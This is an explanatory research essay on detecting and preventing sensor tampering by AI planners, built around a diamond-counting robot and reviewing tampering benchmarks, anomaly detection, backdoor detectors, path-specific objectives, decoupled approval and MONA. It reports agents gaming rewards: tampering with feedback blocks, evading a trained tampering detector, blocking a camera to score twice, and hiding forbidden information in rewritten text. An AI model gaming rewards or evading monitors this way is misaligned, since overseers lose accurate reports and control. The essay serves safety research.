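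- **Probing after concept erasure** first removes the information that the detector must not rely on. It takes the average internal numbers for untrusted cases with all measurements positive, subtracts the average for the other untrusted cases, and deletes the resulting direction from every case. A probe trained on the trusted set then has to find some other sign of success, which might be the diamond.
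- **Exclusion fine-tuning** retrains the whole model. It continues to predict each single measurement on all the data, but it learns the combined prediction only from trusted cases and from untrusted cases with a negative measurement. Training for the combined prediction therefore leaves out every untrusted case in which all the measurements are positive, which gives the model less opportunity to connect signs of tampering with that prediction.

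For comparison, Roger and colleagues also trained detectors on the true answers, which nobody would have in practice. These detectors provide a ceiling.

### What the detectors achieved

The methods are again scored by AUROC, here for telling real positives from fake ones. On the vault dataset, probing for evidence of tampering reached 0.93, dirtiness probing 0.91 and exclusion fine-tuning 0.89. These three methods and probing after concept erasure all beat the baselines. The paper says in one passage that all four came close to the ceiling and in another that none did.

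Results on the other datasets were worse. For the stories, the three probing methods beat the baselines, and probing for evidence of tampering did best, but all three fell far short of a detector trained on the true answers, which was nearly perfect. A plain probe trained on the trusted set scored well below 0.5, so it usually ranked the fakes above the real successes. For the text edits, probing for evidence of tampering again beat the baselines but fell well short of a detector trained on the true answers. For the programs, the baselines beat all the new methods.

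Even the good results on the vault may not have the intended explanation. When Roger and colleagues replaced Python's keywords and symbols with random letters, the scores hardly changed, which suggests that the models relied mostly on patterns in the generated examples rather than an understanding of the code. Exclusion fine-tuning did just as well (0.90) without the part of its training that predicts single measurements on all the data, although the argument for the method depends on that part. However, the detectors performed about as well on kinds of action absent from their training data.

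The vault test set from Roger and colleagues excludes examples in which the diamond is present but at least one measurement would have been positive without it. A robot that fetches two diamonds and then slides in the photograph is a similar case, so the scores don't show whether a detector would flag it.

To use a detector, engineers have to choose a cut-off. For the vault, the team treated the scores as a mixture of two bell curves, one for fakes and one for real successes, and set the cut-off to let through 5% of the fakes. The two best probes in fact let through 3.8% and 3.5%. That is a good result for filtering training data, where some errors are tolerable, but a planner can search for the errors. Suppose the tray robot ranks 100,000 plans, ten of which fake a full tray, and the detector misses each fake with a probability of 5%. The chance that at least one gets through is

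1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%,

and that plan wins, because it has the highest score. With a million plans and a hundred fakes, the chance is over 99%. The benchmark used fixed datasets, so it does not measure how well the detectors hold up when something searches for plans that evade them.

Roger and colleagues expected that simply asking a language model whether the diamond is there would work on at least some of their datasets, and they used GPT-4's answers as the correct ones for the stories. Language models have become much stronger since, so asking would probably work better today. The researchers were worried about cases where a model can extract information from the data that people can't. In those cases, a model that has learned to answer from human writing may give the answer a person would give, which makes it a human simulator.

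### Different causes for the same readings

The methods above are attempts to use an idea from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* considers the same vault and a model that is excellent at predicting what the cameras will show. Normally, the model's predictions for several cameras agree because the cameras all face the same diamond. If someone tampers with the cameras, the predictions agree because that person made the fake footage consistent. The predicted images may be identical in both cases, but different parts of the model's computation should produce them.

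*Mechanistic anomaly detection* aims to detect this difference. It looks for an explanation, in terms of the model's internal computation, of why the predicted readings look good in the trusted cases. It then checks whether the same explanation accounts for the prediction for each new plan. If it doesn't, the plan is suspicious, even if nobody knows how any tampering would work.

Roger and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary helper who understands exactly how the predictor works in trusted cases but knows nothing else. Suppose the tray robot's model predicts both the camera image and the reading of the scale. The helper follows the computation that leads to the predicted image and guesses the weight from it. For a plan that fetches two diamonds, the computation passes through the part that represents stones on the tray, so the helper guesses 0.4 grams. For the photograph, it passes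 through something unfamiliar, so the helper has no basis for a guess. This works only if the model derives both predictions from the same representation of the stones. If it had learned to make each prediction separately, the helper could not infer the weight from the computation behind the image.

The idea has two weaknesses even if the computation has the right form. First, an unusual cause is not always a bad one, so a new but legitimate way of fetching diamonds might also fail the check. Second, when someone other than the robot tries to interfere with the camera, Roger and colleagues see no way for their approach to distinguish a robot that successfully defends the camera from a case in which the interference succeeds, because signs of tampering would have been likely in both cases.

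### Can two causes be impossible to tell apart?

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) also doubts that different causes can always be told apart with a reasonable amount of computation. Its paper *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* takes its best example from number theory. Fermat's test for whether a number n is prime picks a random number a smaller than n and checks whether a^n leaves the remainder a when divided by n. Every prime passes, and almost every other number fails after a few tries. The rare exceptions, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every a.

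The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. A number n with no repeated prime factor passes for every a exactly when p − 1 divides n − 1 for each of its prime factors p. Primes and 561 meet this condition for different reasons. A prime meets it trivially because its only prime factor is itself, while 561 meets it because 2, 10 and 16 all happen to divide 560.

In the analogy, passing the test corresponds to a camera image of a diamond, a prime to a real diamond, and a Carmichael number to tampering. Someone who tests only random numbers can treat the test as a definition of "prime" and almost never be wrong. But a program that searches for a number that passes the test and has some property rare among primes may well return a Carmichael number. Similarly, a planner that searches for good-looking predictions may find tampering instead of a real diamond.

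There are better tests, such as the Rabin–Miller test, which examines the intermediate steps. For 561 and a = 2, it finds that 67² leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 561. If 561 were prime, 1 and 560 would be the only numbers below 561 whose squares leave that remainder, so 561 is not prime. But this test doesn't follow in any obvious way from Fermat's, and mathematicians had Fermat's test long before they found the good ones in the 1970s. Similarly, a network might learn to predict camera images without anyone being able to find a procedure that separates the real diamonds from the fakes.

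The post's author saw about a 20% chance that some precise version of the claim "different mechanisms can always be told apart" is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. The author knew of no function whose output can have two clearly different causes that no known efficient method can tell apart, which supports the claim. Even prime numbers aren't a real counterexample, since good primality tests exist. But the claim would have to hold for every possible circuit, which would be a very surprising fact about mathematics.

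If the claim is false, no training rule can produce an honest reporter, and studying the network's internals won't help either, because there is no efficient procedure to find. The Alignment Research Center considers a fallback that depends on how plans arise. Engineers could make sensors so hard to fool that random actions almost never succeed. A system that regularly proposes successful tampering would then have to be aiming at it, and whatever causes it to do so might be detectable, even if the predictor's computation shows no difference.

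The worry seems remote for the photograph on the tray, since a good model has to predict the empty tray that reappears when the photograph slides away. ARC calls the opposite case extremely weird, because the model would in a sense not "know" whether it was predicting a diamond or a fake. The argument is stronger when no later observation would reveal the tampering.

### Detectors since 2023

Later experiments mostly tested anomaly detection on models with two known ways of producing an answer. EleutherAI's *mad research update* describes "quirky" language models that the research group trained in 2023. The models learned to answer as accurately as they could when a question began with "Alice:" and to apply an unreliable rule of thumb, which sometimes gives the right answer, when it began with "Bob:". A detector has to determine from the model's internals which method produced an answer.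 This resembles the tray, where the same report of two diamonds may come from stones or from a picture.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tried many combinations of internal features and scoring rules on such models. Their detectors flagged cases that differed substantially from the training cases. Some worked very well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. This unevenness is worse than a uniformly mediocre result, because engineers who don't have true answers can't check which detector suits their task. Johnston and colleagues think the methods may be good enough for low-stakes uses, but that high-stakes uses need better detectors and better ways of evaluating them.

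*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) presents a newer method that measures how well a set of trusted examples explains a model's output, and flags the output if they explain it poorly. The method doesn't look for unusual internal numbers, partly because a model can disguise them. The main tests used *backdoors*, hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a network so that, for example, any picture with a certain small mark gets the wrong label. On a standard collection of backdoored image classifiers, with seven attacks and four datasets, the method had an average effectiveness rating of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the next best method. It also beat earlier methods on several kinds of backdoor in language models, including models deliberately altered to hide the backdoor from detectors.

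These results are encouraging about disguise, but a backdoor is a separate mechanism that an attacker adds to the network, whereas a world model uses its ordinary knowledge of pictures and cameras to predict the effect of a photograph over the lens. Roger and colleagues also pointed out in 2023 that data about backdoors usually lack several measurements of the same fact, so researchers can't use them to test whether contradictions between measurements help detect tampering.

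The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has meanwhile changed its focus. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes the narrower goal of understanding a network's outputs better than one could by running it on random inputs. In another ARC publication, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, mechanistic anomaly detection is an optional tool for checking whether outputs look good for the right reasons. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, by a researcher who worked at ARC for a little over a year, explains how working on its central problems made the researcher sceptical of the agenda. The original question of whether a general method can separate real readings from faked ones remains open.

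### Are there enough good measurements?

Detecting tampering requires measurements, preferably several, that are reliable unless tampered with. One critic of the Redwood benchmark objected that nobody can build such measurements for most of the important tasks people will want advanced AI to do.

Roger and colleagues are more optimistic. In their example of an AI running a power plant, the most worrying failures are concrete and show up quickly, such as buying electricity and reselling it instead of generating any, or hacking the meters. Good measurements would reveal these failures unless the AI interfered with them, and a tampering detector would catch that interference. They think many tasks are like this, but note that the measurements can cover only effects that appear soon, perhaps within a week, and only outcomes that people can understand. If an AI does alignment research and people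 can recognize a finished solution but can't judge the steps towards it, even a perfect tampering detector won't reveal that the AI is avoiding good work.

A reply in the comments on Redwood's follow-up post extends the idea of a measurement further. People would grade a report on everything the AI did and how this affected, say, a company's code, bank account and customer reviews. A detector would lower the grade if the AI had interfered with the report or the people reading it. This covers many more tasks, but it loses part of what made the problem easier. The post says that the measurements should be sufficient when there is no tampering, so that honest mistakes don't matter, but people who grade long reports make honest mistakes.

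The critic seems right about work that people can't evaluate, but the objection is weak for a planner that counts objects such as diamonds. A stone's weight, its hardness and the way it bends light help identify it as a diamond, and none of these properties depends on the camera.

Another commenter on the follow-up post worried that training an AI against a detector would reward it both for not tampering and for tampering in ways the detector misses, and that a sufficiently capable AI might end up doing the second. The reply was that a detector based on the structure of the AI's computation might keep up as the AI improves. This remains a hope, and the benchmark paper lists training a policy against its detectors as future work.

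### Tracing a plan's gain through a schema

An explicit schema makes detecting tampering much easier in some respects. The SmartVault's engineers have to search a neural network for whatever represents the diamond. If the tray robot's world model has named variables for the stones on the tray, the state of the lens and the recognizer's reported count, the robot's engineers can check directly how a plan raises that count. They rerun the model's prediction with one variable held fixed and see how much of the gain remains.

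Suppose the tray is empty at the start, and the recognizer mistakes every piece of cut glass for a diamond.

| Plan | Predicted report | With the lens held clear | With the diamonds held at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch two diamonds | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Slide in the photograph | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Fetch two, then slide in the photograph | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| Fetch three pieces of cut glass | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Holding the lens clear removes any gain that comes from tampering with the camera. This exposes the photograph and shows that only two of the ten diamonds reported in the third plan are present. It doesn't expose the glass, because mistaking glass for diamonds doesn't involve tampering with the camera. Holding the number of diamonds at zero exposes both the photograph and the glass, because any diamonds still reported must be caused by something other than diamonds.

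A model that can pass this check has a variable for real diamonds, so engineers could score that variable directly and skip the check. The check is most useful when the score comes from something other than that variable. One example is the estimator that always assumed a clear lens. Its planner valued the photograph at about nine diamonds, even though the planner's own model included the lens. Rerunning the prediction with a clear lens would have removed nearly all of that value.

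Christiano and colleagues considered a similar idea for networks without named variables. They proposed penalizing reporters for relying on late steps of the predictor's computation. The predicted video comes at the end, so a reporter that needs it is suspicious, while a direct translator should be able to answer from earlier steps. Their counterexample is a robber who first rigs the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but it is still uncertain whether the robber will take it. A reporter that answers as early as possible may therefore report what people will believe instead of whether the diamond is safe. In a schema, the engineers choose the variable by its name and causes instead of by how early the model computes it, so this particular problem doesn't arise.

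However, the name may be inaccurate if the rules came from the recognizer's outputs. "Diamonds on tray" may then include the five pictures on the display, and keeping the lens clear would not change that. Readable rules still allow some simple audits. Fetching a diamond adds one to the tray and removes one from the drawer, while switching on the display adds five and removes none. Engineers could have a program list every rule that creates diamonds without using anything up. For a machine that really makes diamonds, the audit would instead have to check that carbon disappears from somewhere else.

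### When the schema has no variable for the camera

Such audits fail when the fake is consistent. Suppose the robot can feed an old recording of itself fetching ten diamonds into the camera's cable. The recognizer then registers the drawer as emptying and the tray as filling. If the schema has no variable for the camera, the learned rule for playing the recording is that it moves ten diamonds from the drawer to the tray, the same effect as ten real trips. No diamond appears from nowhere, and there is no camera variable to hold fixed. Within the model, the two plans differ only in the names of their actions.

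Engineers then need information from outside the schema, such as a second measurement. If the robot also predicts the scale's reading, it should predict that playing the recording will show ten diamonds on camera and nothing on the scale. Roger and colleagues' best probe learned from this kind of contradiction. Comparing the two predictions would also catch the earlier plan that combined the display with the weight of the robot's arm. But penalizing contradictions favors plans that avoid them. The planner could play the recording and also put a two-gram pebble, which weighs as much as ten diamonds, on the tray. Both measurements would then agree, and the plan would be a fake positive.

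A short list of rules gives a detector nothing to examine beyond the rules themselves, and the rule for the recording contains only "ten diamonds move". If the system also has a neural network that predicts video or interprets images, that network may still represent the difference between a live picture and a recording, and a probe could look for it there. The schema's variables then serve as the reporter. If engineers train the network to fill in those variables using a recognizer's labels, it may learn what the recognizer would report instead of what is on the tray, just as the human simulator learns what a person would report.

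Adding a camera variable to the schema helps only with the kinds of interference that someone thought to describe. A variable for whether the lens is covered lets the check catch the photograph, but not a recording fed into the cable or a changed number in the recognizer's software.

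## Which design choices make the goal track real objects?

A detector can reject a plan that tampers, but the planner can still score higher by finding a tampering plan that the detector misses. Engineers can also try to remove this incentive. Scoring predicted states does so if the world model is accurate about diamonds and cameras. Some of the choices below aim to make the model accurate, while others change the score or the feedback the agent learns from.

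### Put the camera in the world model

The estimator that always assumed a clear lens gave its planner a reason to use the photograph. A fuller world model treats the lens, the cable and the recognizer's program as parts of the world that actions can change. Everitt and colleagues write this as

o = O(s; θ),

where s describes the objects, o is the observation, and θ is the relationship between them. For the tray, θ might be "clear" or "covered by the photograph". An estimator that works out s and θ together gives no weight to a report that the robot itself caused.

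This estimator can also allow for interference by other people. In the earlier example, there was a 1% chance of ten diamonds on the tray, and a report of ten raised it to 90.6%. Now add a 1% chance that a visitor has left the photograph under the lens. A report of ten can arise in four ways:

| On the tray | Lens | Probability of this case and a report of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Ten diamonds | Clear | 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.0094 |
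| Ten diamonds | Photograph | 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 |
| Nothing | Photograph | 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 |
| Nothing | Clear | 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.0010 |

The probability of ten real diamonds is now about 47%. If the chance that a visitor left a photograph under the camera is 0.1% instead of 1%, the probability is 83%. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how often visitors leave photographs under cameras, which nobody has measured.

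Engineers could partly address interference that nobody thought to describe by adding a catch-all state to the robot's model, "camera fault, cause unknown", in which the camera's reports carry no information about the tray. They could specify that any action touching the camera, its cable or its computer is likely to lead to this state. Feeding a recording into the cable would then leave the robot's beliefs about the tray unchanged, even though the model doesn't represent recordings. The rule wouldn't cover placing a mirror beside the tray, because that doesn't involve touching the camera.

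The robot also needs a reason to keep its view clear. Everitt and colleagues point out that a reward function can be designed to reward the agent only when the history makes it clear that the task is complete, which encourages the agent to produce such histories. But giving reward only above a cut-off also encourages the agent to choose a convenient test, as with the stones that counted only once the robot's belief reached 0.9.

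### Fit the rules to physical measurements

Animals have a similar problem with food, and they solve it partly with dedicated chemical senses. The tongue and nose respond to what food contains, so a picture of a meal doesn't fool them. Sweeteners can fool the tongue, but people have found substitutes for sugar and fat much harder to make than convincing pictures of food.

Jewellers test diamonds with a comparable instrument, which presses a heated tip against the stone and measures how fast the heat drains away. Diamond conducts heat far better than glass, so cut glass fails the test, and a photograph can't pass because there is no stone to press. Like the scale, this instrument would keep the display's pictures out of the training log.

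Eating also uses up the food, but testing a diamond leaves it intact, so a robot credited for every positive test could keep testing the same stone. The log must therefore record how many different stones passed, for example by having the robot drop each tested stone into a closed box on a scale.

Engineers don't have to test every result. Suppose an action produces a false diamond in one use out of 50. Testing 100 randomly chosen uses would reveal at least one false diamond with a probability of

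1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87%.

They would have to do this for each kind of action, and combinations that never occurred in training would remain untested.

The robot may still use its camera to choose stones from the drawer. If 80% of the stones that the recognizer labels as diamonds pass the heat test, a rule fitted to the test results will predict that fetching such a stone adds 0.8 diamonds on average. That estimate is correct for this drawer but too high for a drawer with more glass.

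The drawer experiments by Luo and colleagues support this choice, since training on the simulator's measurement of the middle drawer raised success without a clear rise in wrong-object failures. But measuring one object does not prevent unwanted changes to others. The share of attempts that opened the upper drawer, including attempts that also succeeded, still rose by 5.0 percentage points, with an interval of about 0.6 to 9.6. With Robometer as the reward, it rose by 15.7 points.

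The decision to stop the robot should also be based on a measurement. Robometer's published training method ends an attempt once the model is more than 60% confident of success. In a test on drawer attempts, 89% of the wrong-object failures met this condition, compared with only 73% of the successes.

### Use sensors that fail for different reasons

Moissanite, a synthetic gem, conducts heat well enough to pass as diamond on many heat testers, and it would look like diamond on most cameras. Other instruments can distinguish the two, so engineers might combine several kinds of sensor.

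Suppose one plan in 10,000 makes the camera's recognizer report ten diamonds on a tray with no diamonds, and one in 10,000 makes the heat tester do the same. If these errors are unrelated, only one plan in 100 million fools both, and a search over 100,000 plans has a 0.1% chance of finding one. But if one in twenty of the plans that fool the camera also fools the tester, perhaps because those plans put moissanite on the tray, the chance rises to 39%. Two cameras that share a recognizer would do even worse, because most of the recognizer's mistakes would affect both.

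These figures apply to plans drawn at random. A planner whose model includes both sensors can look for a way to fool each one separately and combine the two tricks in one plan, as it did when it switched on the display and leaned on the scale. Each additional sensor then makes the plan longer but not much harder to find. A sensor that the robot's arm can't reach gives better protection than another that it can.

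### Rebuild the scene and allow for unknown objects

Like AIXI-atomic, a recognizer can imagine a scene, compare the image that scene would produce with the real image, and revise the scene until the two images match. This approach is called inverse graphics, and *Thinking in Blender* (2026) traces it to Roberts's "Blocks World" of 1963. *IR3D-Bench* (2025) relates it to analysis by synthesis, the idea that perception works by forming hypotheses that explain what the senses receive.

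Every diamond in the count then has to explain part of the image, including its outline, highlights and shadow. The recognizer looks for the scene with the lowest total of

mismatch with the image + cost of the objects in the scene.

An object of type "unknown" can match any pixels, but it carries a high fixed penalty, say 30. The recognizer adds each candidate's penalty to its mismatch with the image and reports the one with the lowest total. If a diamond has a penalty of 5 and leaves a mismatch of 10, its total is 15, so the recognizer reports a diamond. If the best diamond match leaves a mismatch of 40, its total is 45, so the recognizer reports "unknown" instead. A planner that counts diamonds gains nothing from unknown objects, so it has less incentive to collect things that aren't diamonds but look more like diamonds than like any other known type.

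A single camera may be unable to distinguish ten real diamonds from a flawless photograph of them, because both can produce the same pixels. A second viewpoint or a depth camera may tell them apart, since a round diamond weighing 0.2 grams stands about 4 millimetres high and the photograph is flat. However, depth cameras often give poor readings for transparent objects such as diamonds.

Existing systems also depend on ordinary recognizers. *Differentiable Inverse Graphics for Zero-shot Scene Reconstruction and Robot Grasping* (2026) describes a robot that reconstructs a scene from a colour and depth camera and uses the reconstruction to grasp unfamiliar objects. It starts with the output of two learned models, an object detector and a segmentation model that marks the pixels belonging to each object. If the detector misses a stone, the later steps may have nothing to correct. *Thinking in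 Blender* explores whether vision-language models can build a scene in stages with repeated visual checks. If the same model builds and checks the scene, it may miss its own mistakes.

Real trays are likely to be difficult. *4DCodeBench* (2026) tests AI agents on rebuilding moving scenes. Agents scored lower on real scenes than on synthetic ones, by 0.73 standard deviations on questions about the scene's content and 0.88 on visual similarity. They also scored lower on scenes with several kinds of material than on scenes with one, by 0.57 and 0.39 standard deviations on the same two measures.

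Better reconstructions could also let Luo and colleagues' re-rendering repair work without a simulator, though any reconstruction errors would carry over into the repair. Reconstruction still can't detect a good recording fed into the cable, because the recording shows a consistent scene.

### Leave the lens out of the score

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose a score that ignores whatever an agent achieves through certain parts of the world. They call a part *delicate* if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to abuse. For the tray robot, the delicate part, Z, would be the lens, the cable and the recognizer's program, while the stones would belong to the rest of the world, S.

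To score an action a, the planner predicts what happens to S if it takes a, but gives Z the values it would have had under a default action, such as standing still:

score(a) = expected reward with S as it would be after a, and Z as it would be after the default.

When the reward is the recognized count, this amounts to rerunning each plan with the lens held clear, so the photograph again scores 0 and fetching two diamonds scores 2. But the planner now uses the result to choose a plan, whereas engineers used it earlier to inspect one.

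Farquhar and colleagues prove that the resulting agent has no *instrumental control incentive* over Z. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) explains that this concept is about whether an optimal policy would benefit or suffer from gaining control over a variable. It differs from intention, which is about the agent's reasons for choosing its policy.

In their simplest example, an agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1. The short path would earn 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push that person into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and collects 10. If the person's position is delicate, the agent plans as if the short path will stay blocked whatever it does, so it takes the long one. But if the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short path, because it responds to changes it had no reason to cause.

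Designers can set the default for Z by predicting how it would develop under a trusted policy, writing a rule for how it normally develops, or freezing it at its present value. If a photograph already covers the lens, freezing Z gives every plan a score of 10, so the robot has no reason to fetch anything. A rule that the lens is always clear avoids that problem. But none of these defaults gives the robot a reason to remove the photograph or keep its own arm out of the camera's view, because the benefit would come through the effect on Z, which doesn't affect the score.

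The method also relies on Z being *stable*, meaning that ordinary behaviour rarely harms it by accident. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in a simulation where users became more interested in whatever articles a recommender showed them. Treating users' preferences as delicate slowed their drift with little loss of accuracy, but the preferences drifted even when recommendations were random. If a robot's normal work happened to spray glittering dust onto the lens, a path-specific objective would neither encourage nor discourage the spraying.

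Experiments can't, in general, measure these scores beyond a single time step, because that would require seeing in the same run how the stones behave when the robot fetches and how the lens behaves when the robot stands still. A simulator can replay the same random events under both actions, and a schema with a lens variable allows the same calculation.

### Collect feedback on actions the robot didn't take

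Robots that learn from people's ratings have a related problem, because an action may corrupt its own rating. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposes that, during training, the agent draw two actions independently from its policy in each situation, carry out one and ask for a rating of the other. The rating covers an action's long-term consequences, so the agent learns to pick the highest-rated action without planning for later ratings.

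Suppose people rate fetching at 2 and sliding in the photograph at 0, but the photograph adds 10 to whatever rating arrives while it is in place. An agent that asks about the action it takes receives 2 for fetching and 10 for the photograph, so it learns to use the photograph. With decoupled approval, and both actions equally common, the photograph is in place half the time whichever action the rating concerns. The average ratings are

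fetching: 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 7,
photograph: 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5.

Fetching leads by 2, as it should. Uesato and colleagues proved that if tampering adds the same amount to every rating, the average update is the same as it would be with untampered ratings.

They consider this assumption too strong for many real cases. If the photograph adds 10 only to ratings of the photograph, its average rating is 10p, where p is the fraction of the time the agent uses it. Fetching gets 2, so training makes the agent use the photograph more if p is above 0.2 and less if p is below 0.2.

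The experiments took place in REALab, a simulated three-dimensional world that Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) designed for studying tampering. Most simulators send the agent its reward through a channel it can't alter. In REALab, the distance between two blocks on the floor represents the feedback, and the agent can push or throw them. Moving one block corrupts the next reading, while moving the other corrupts all later ones.

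The agent had to collect small apples worth 1 each, then unlock a door and take a large apple worth 10. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the reading was ever off by more than 10.

| Feedback used in training | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| True reward, read from the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
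| Rating of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Rating of a separately drawn action | 6% | 13.7 |
| True reward, through a secure channel | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from using ratings without planning for later ones. Decoupling then reduced tampering from 18% to 6%, the same rate as for an agent that had nothing to gain from moving the blocks. With Q-learning, another learning algorithm, decoupling reduced tampering from 26% to 12%.

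The detector in the second row caught every episode of tampering by an agent that hadn't trained against it. An agent that had trained against it learned to spin between the blocks, moving each a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

These results depend on unusually good ratings, which came from a network that had already learned the task, and so the value of each action, through the secure channel. Each result also averages only two training runs.

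*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, developed the idea of ratings without long-range planning. One of its tests is Camera Dropbox, a small grid where an agent should push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. The agent can block the camera's view with a box and then score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that, in the released results, agents with ordinary training used this trick in 91.5% of episodes, while agents trained with MONA never used it and did the task as intended in 99.9%.

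The ratings in that test came from a known good policy. When Heath replaced them with ratings from a trained classifier, the best agent never blocked the camera either, but it did the task as intended in only 11.9% of episodes. The lack of camera blocking is weak evidence of safety, because the agents mostly failed to learn the task and trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work.

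Raters also have to judge the action itself rather than score its results. In another MONA test, an agent rewrites a loan application and then decides on it. When ratings were based on the outcome after a fixed copy of the agent finished the task, the agent again hid forbidden information in the rewritten text. MONA also doesn't prevent single-step tricks, so if sliding in the photograph is one action, the raters have to recognize that it is bad.

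A planner that searches for the highest count doesn't learn from ratings in this way, but its engineers could have people rate proposed plans before the robot carries them out. A photograph can't affect ratings that people gave before it was in place. However, people can't rate 100,000 plans, and if a trained model rates them instead, the search can exploit that model's mistakes. The raters also need accurate descriptions, because they will approve the recording if the world model describes it as "ten diamonds move to the tray".

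### Ask which diamonds the operators mean

A goal description may match several variables in a learned model. Suppose a robot's model has one variable for stones that sparkle like diamonds and another for stones that conduct heat like diamonds, and the robot considers each equally likely to be the goal. It can fetch ten pieces of cut glass, fetch two diamonds, or first ask which stones are wanted.

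| Plan | Score if the goal is sparkle | Score if the goal is heat | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch ten pieces of glass | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Fetch two diamonds | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Ask, then choose | 10 | 2 | 6 |

Asking has the highest average, but only by 1. If asking takes as much time as fetching two diamonds, the robot will fetch the glass without asking. Being uncertain about the goal is therefore not enough. A safer rule would make the robot ask whenever the best plan depends on which goal is correct, whatever the averages are.

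A good question shows the operators a case where the candidates differ, such as a piece of cut glass. If each answer rules out half the candidates, four questions are enough to choose among sixteen. The operators can answer reliably only if they can tell the stones apart, so they may need the heat tester too.

The agent should treat the answers as evidence of what the operators meant, which it can't change. Uesato and colleagues note that agents with this kind of uncertainty have a reason to keep their sources of feedback reliable, but that the approach needs accurate estimates of uncertainty, which are hard to get from neural networks. Everitt and colleagues add that the agent can't learn from data how answers relate to the true goal, because it never observes that goal, so designers have to specify the relationship. If they get it wrong, the agent may dismiss a valid correction as uninformative.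 Everitt and colleagues therefore suggest an agent that also has no reason to resist changes to its learning process, so that users can replace the process if it causes problems.

Designers can ask about a model's variables only if people can read the model. *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* argues that reading an AI's world model, without understanding its plans or values, would be enough for alignment. Designers could then aim the goal at something deep in the model instead of at sensor data, and train a new agent or write a search procedure around it. The post acknowledges contrary evidence from language models. After researchers edited one to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it described the tower as being in Rome but didn't mention it when asked about Rome. A diamond variable with this fault would be a poor goal, because changing it might not change the predicted weight of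 the tray.

*Natural Latents* (2025) gives conditions that guarantee two agents with different models can translate a variable from one model to the other. The variable has to account for everything that some observable parts of the world have in common, and each part has to reveal it even when some of the others are missing. Whether a stone is diamond roughly meets these conditions when the parts are its hardness, density and heat conduction. When the parts are patches of a camera image, however, the shared variable may be "a picture with diamonds in it", which also fits a photograph of diamonds, so the theory doesn't remove the need for physical measurements.

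In a 2025 post, *Research Agenda*, Ruthenis proposes building a readable world model with no agent attached. The plan is to search for the shortest description of a large body of data in a language that people understand, such as Python. A neural network would make the description long, because every one of its parameters would have to be written out, so Ruthenis expects the shortest description to consist of simple, readable steps. The post divides the work into three problems:

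- Learning a high-level concept from its parts. Ruthenis considers the theory well developed.
- Recognizing a known concept when it appears in different data, as when the same cup moves across an image. This has no formal statement yet.
- Sorting raw data into sets from which a program could learn concepts. This has barely begun.

The argument also assumes that the world breaks down into simple steps. The main evidence for this is that people manage to understand the world.

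*Finding Goals in the World Model*, a 2022 proposal, describes a program that would look for an operator's goals instead of a physical object. The program would find the operator in the world model, work out how that person would act in many situations, and favour simple goals that those actions serve better than random actions would. A planner would then score the model's internal states by those goals. According to the proposal, nobody knows, even in principle, how to identify all the computations that a neural network's world model represents. The program might also mistake a chess computer or a thermometer for the operator. Finding diamonds should be easier than finding a person's values, but the engineers would still have to find the right variable in the world model and check it against real diamonds.

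### The choices compared

The table covers each choice separately, for a tray robot that can interfere with the scene, the sensor or the recognizer's software. The last column is about cut glass that the recognizer classifies as diamond.

| Design choice | Photograph or mirror in the scene | Replaced camera or recording in the cable | Altered recognizer software | Ordinary misreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
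| Score predicted states | Blocks it if the model predicts that the tray stays empty | Blocks it if the model doesn't count recorded diamonds | Blocks it if the model doesn't treat reports as diamonds | Fails if the model learned that glass is diamond |
| Put the camera in the world model | Blocks it if the model covers lenses and mirrors | Blocks it if the model covers the cable or has a general fault state | Blocks it if the model covers the software | Helps a little, because known error rates lower the robot's confidence |
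| Fit rules to physical measurements | Blocks it, because the log shows no new diamonds | Blocks it unless the robot can also affect the measuring instrument | Blocks it, because the software supplies no labels | Corrects the average, but the robot may still pick glass |
| Use several different sensors | Helps, because a picture doesn't pass a heat test | Helps, because the robot has to fool every sensor | Helps only if each sensor has its own program | Helps if the sensors make different mistakes |
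| Rebuild the scene | Helps if there is depth data or a second view | Fails, because a recording shows a consistent scene | Fails, because altered software can report any scene | Helps if the reconstruction captures how glass bends light |
| Leave the lens out of the score | Blocks it if the model separates the view from the stones | Blocks it if the cable is listed as delicate | Blocks it if the software is listed as delicate | Fails, because glass raises the count through the stones |
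| Rate actions not taken | Blocks it if it shifts all ratings equally | Blocks it on the same condition | Blocks it on the same condition | Fails unless the raters know which stones are glass |
| Ask the operators | Helps by ruling out pictures as the goal | Helps by ruling out camera data as the goal, but not if the model believes the recording | Helps by ruling out reports as the goal, but doesn't protect the software | Helps if the operators can identify glass |
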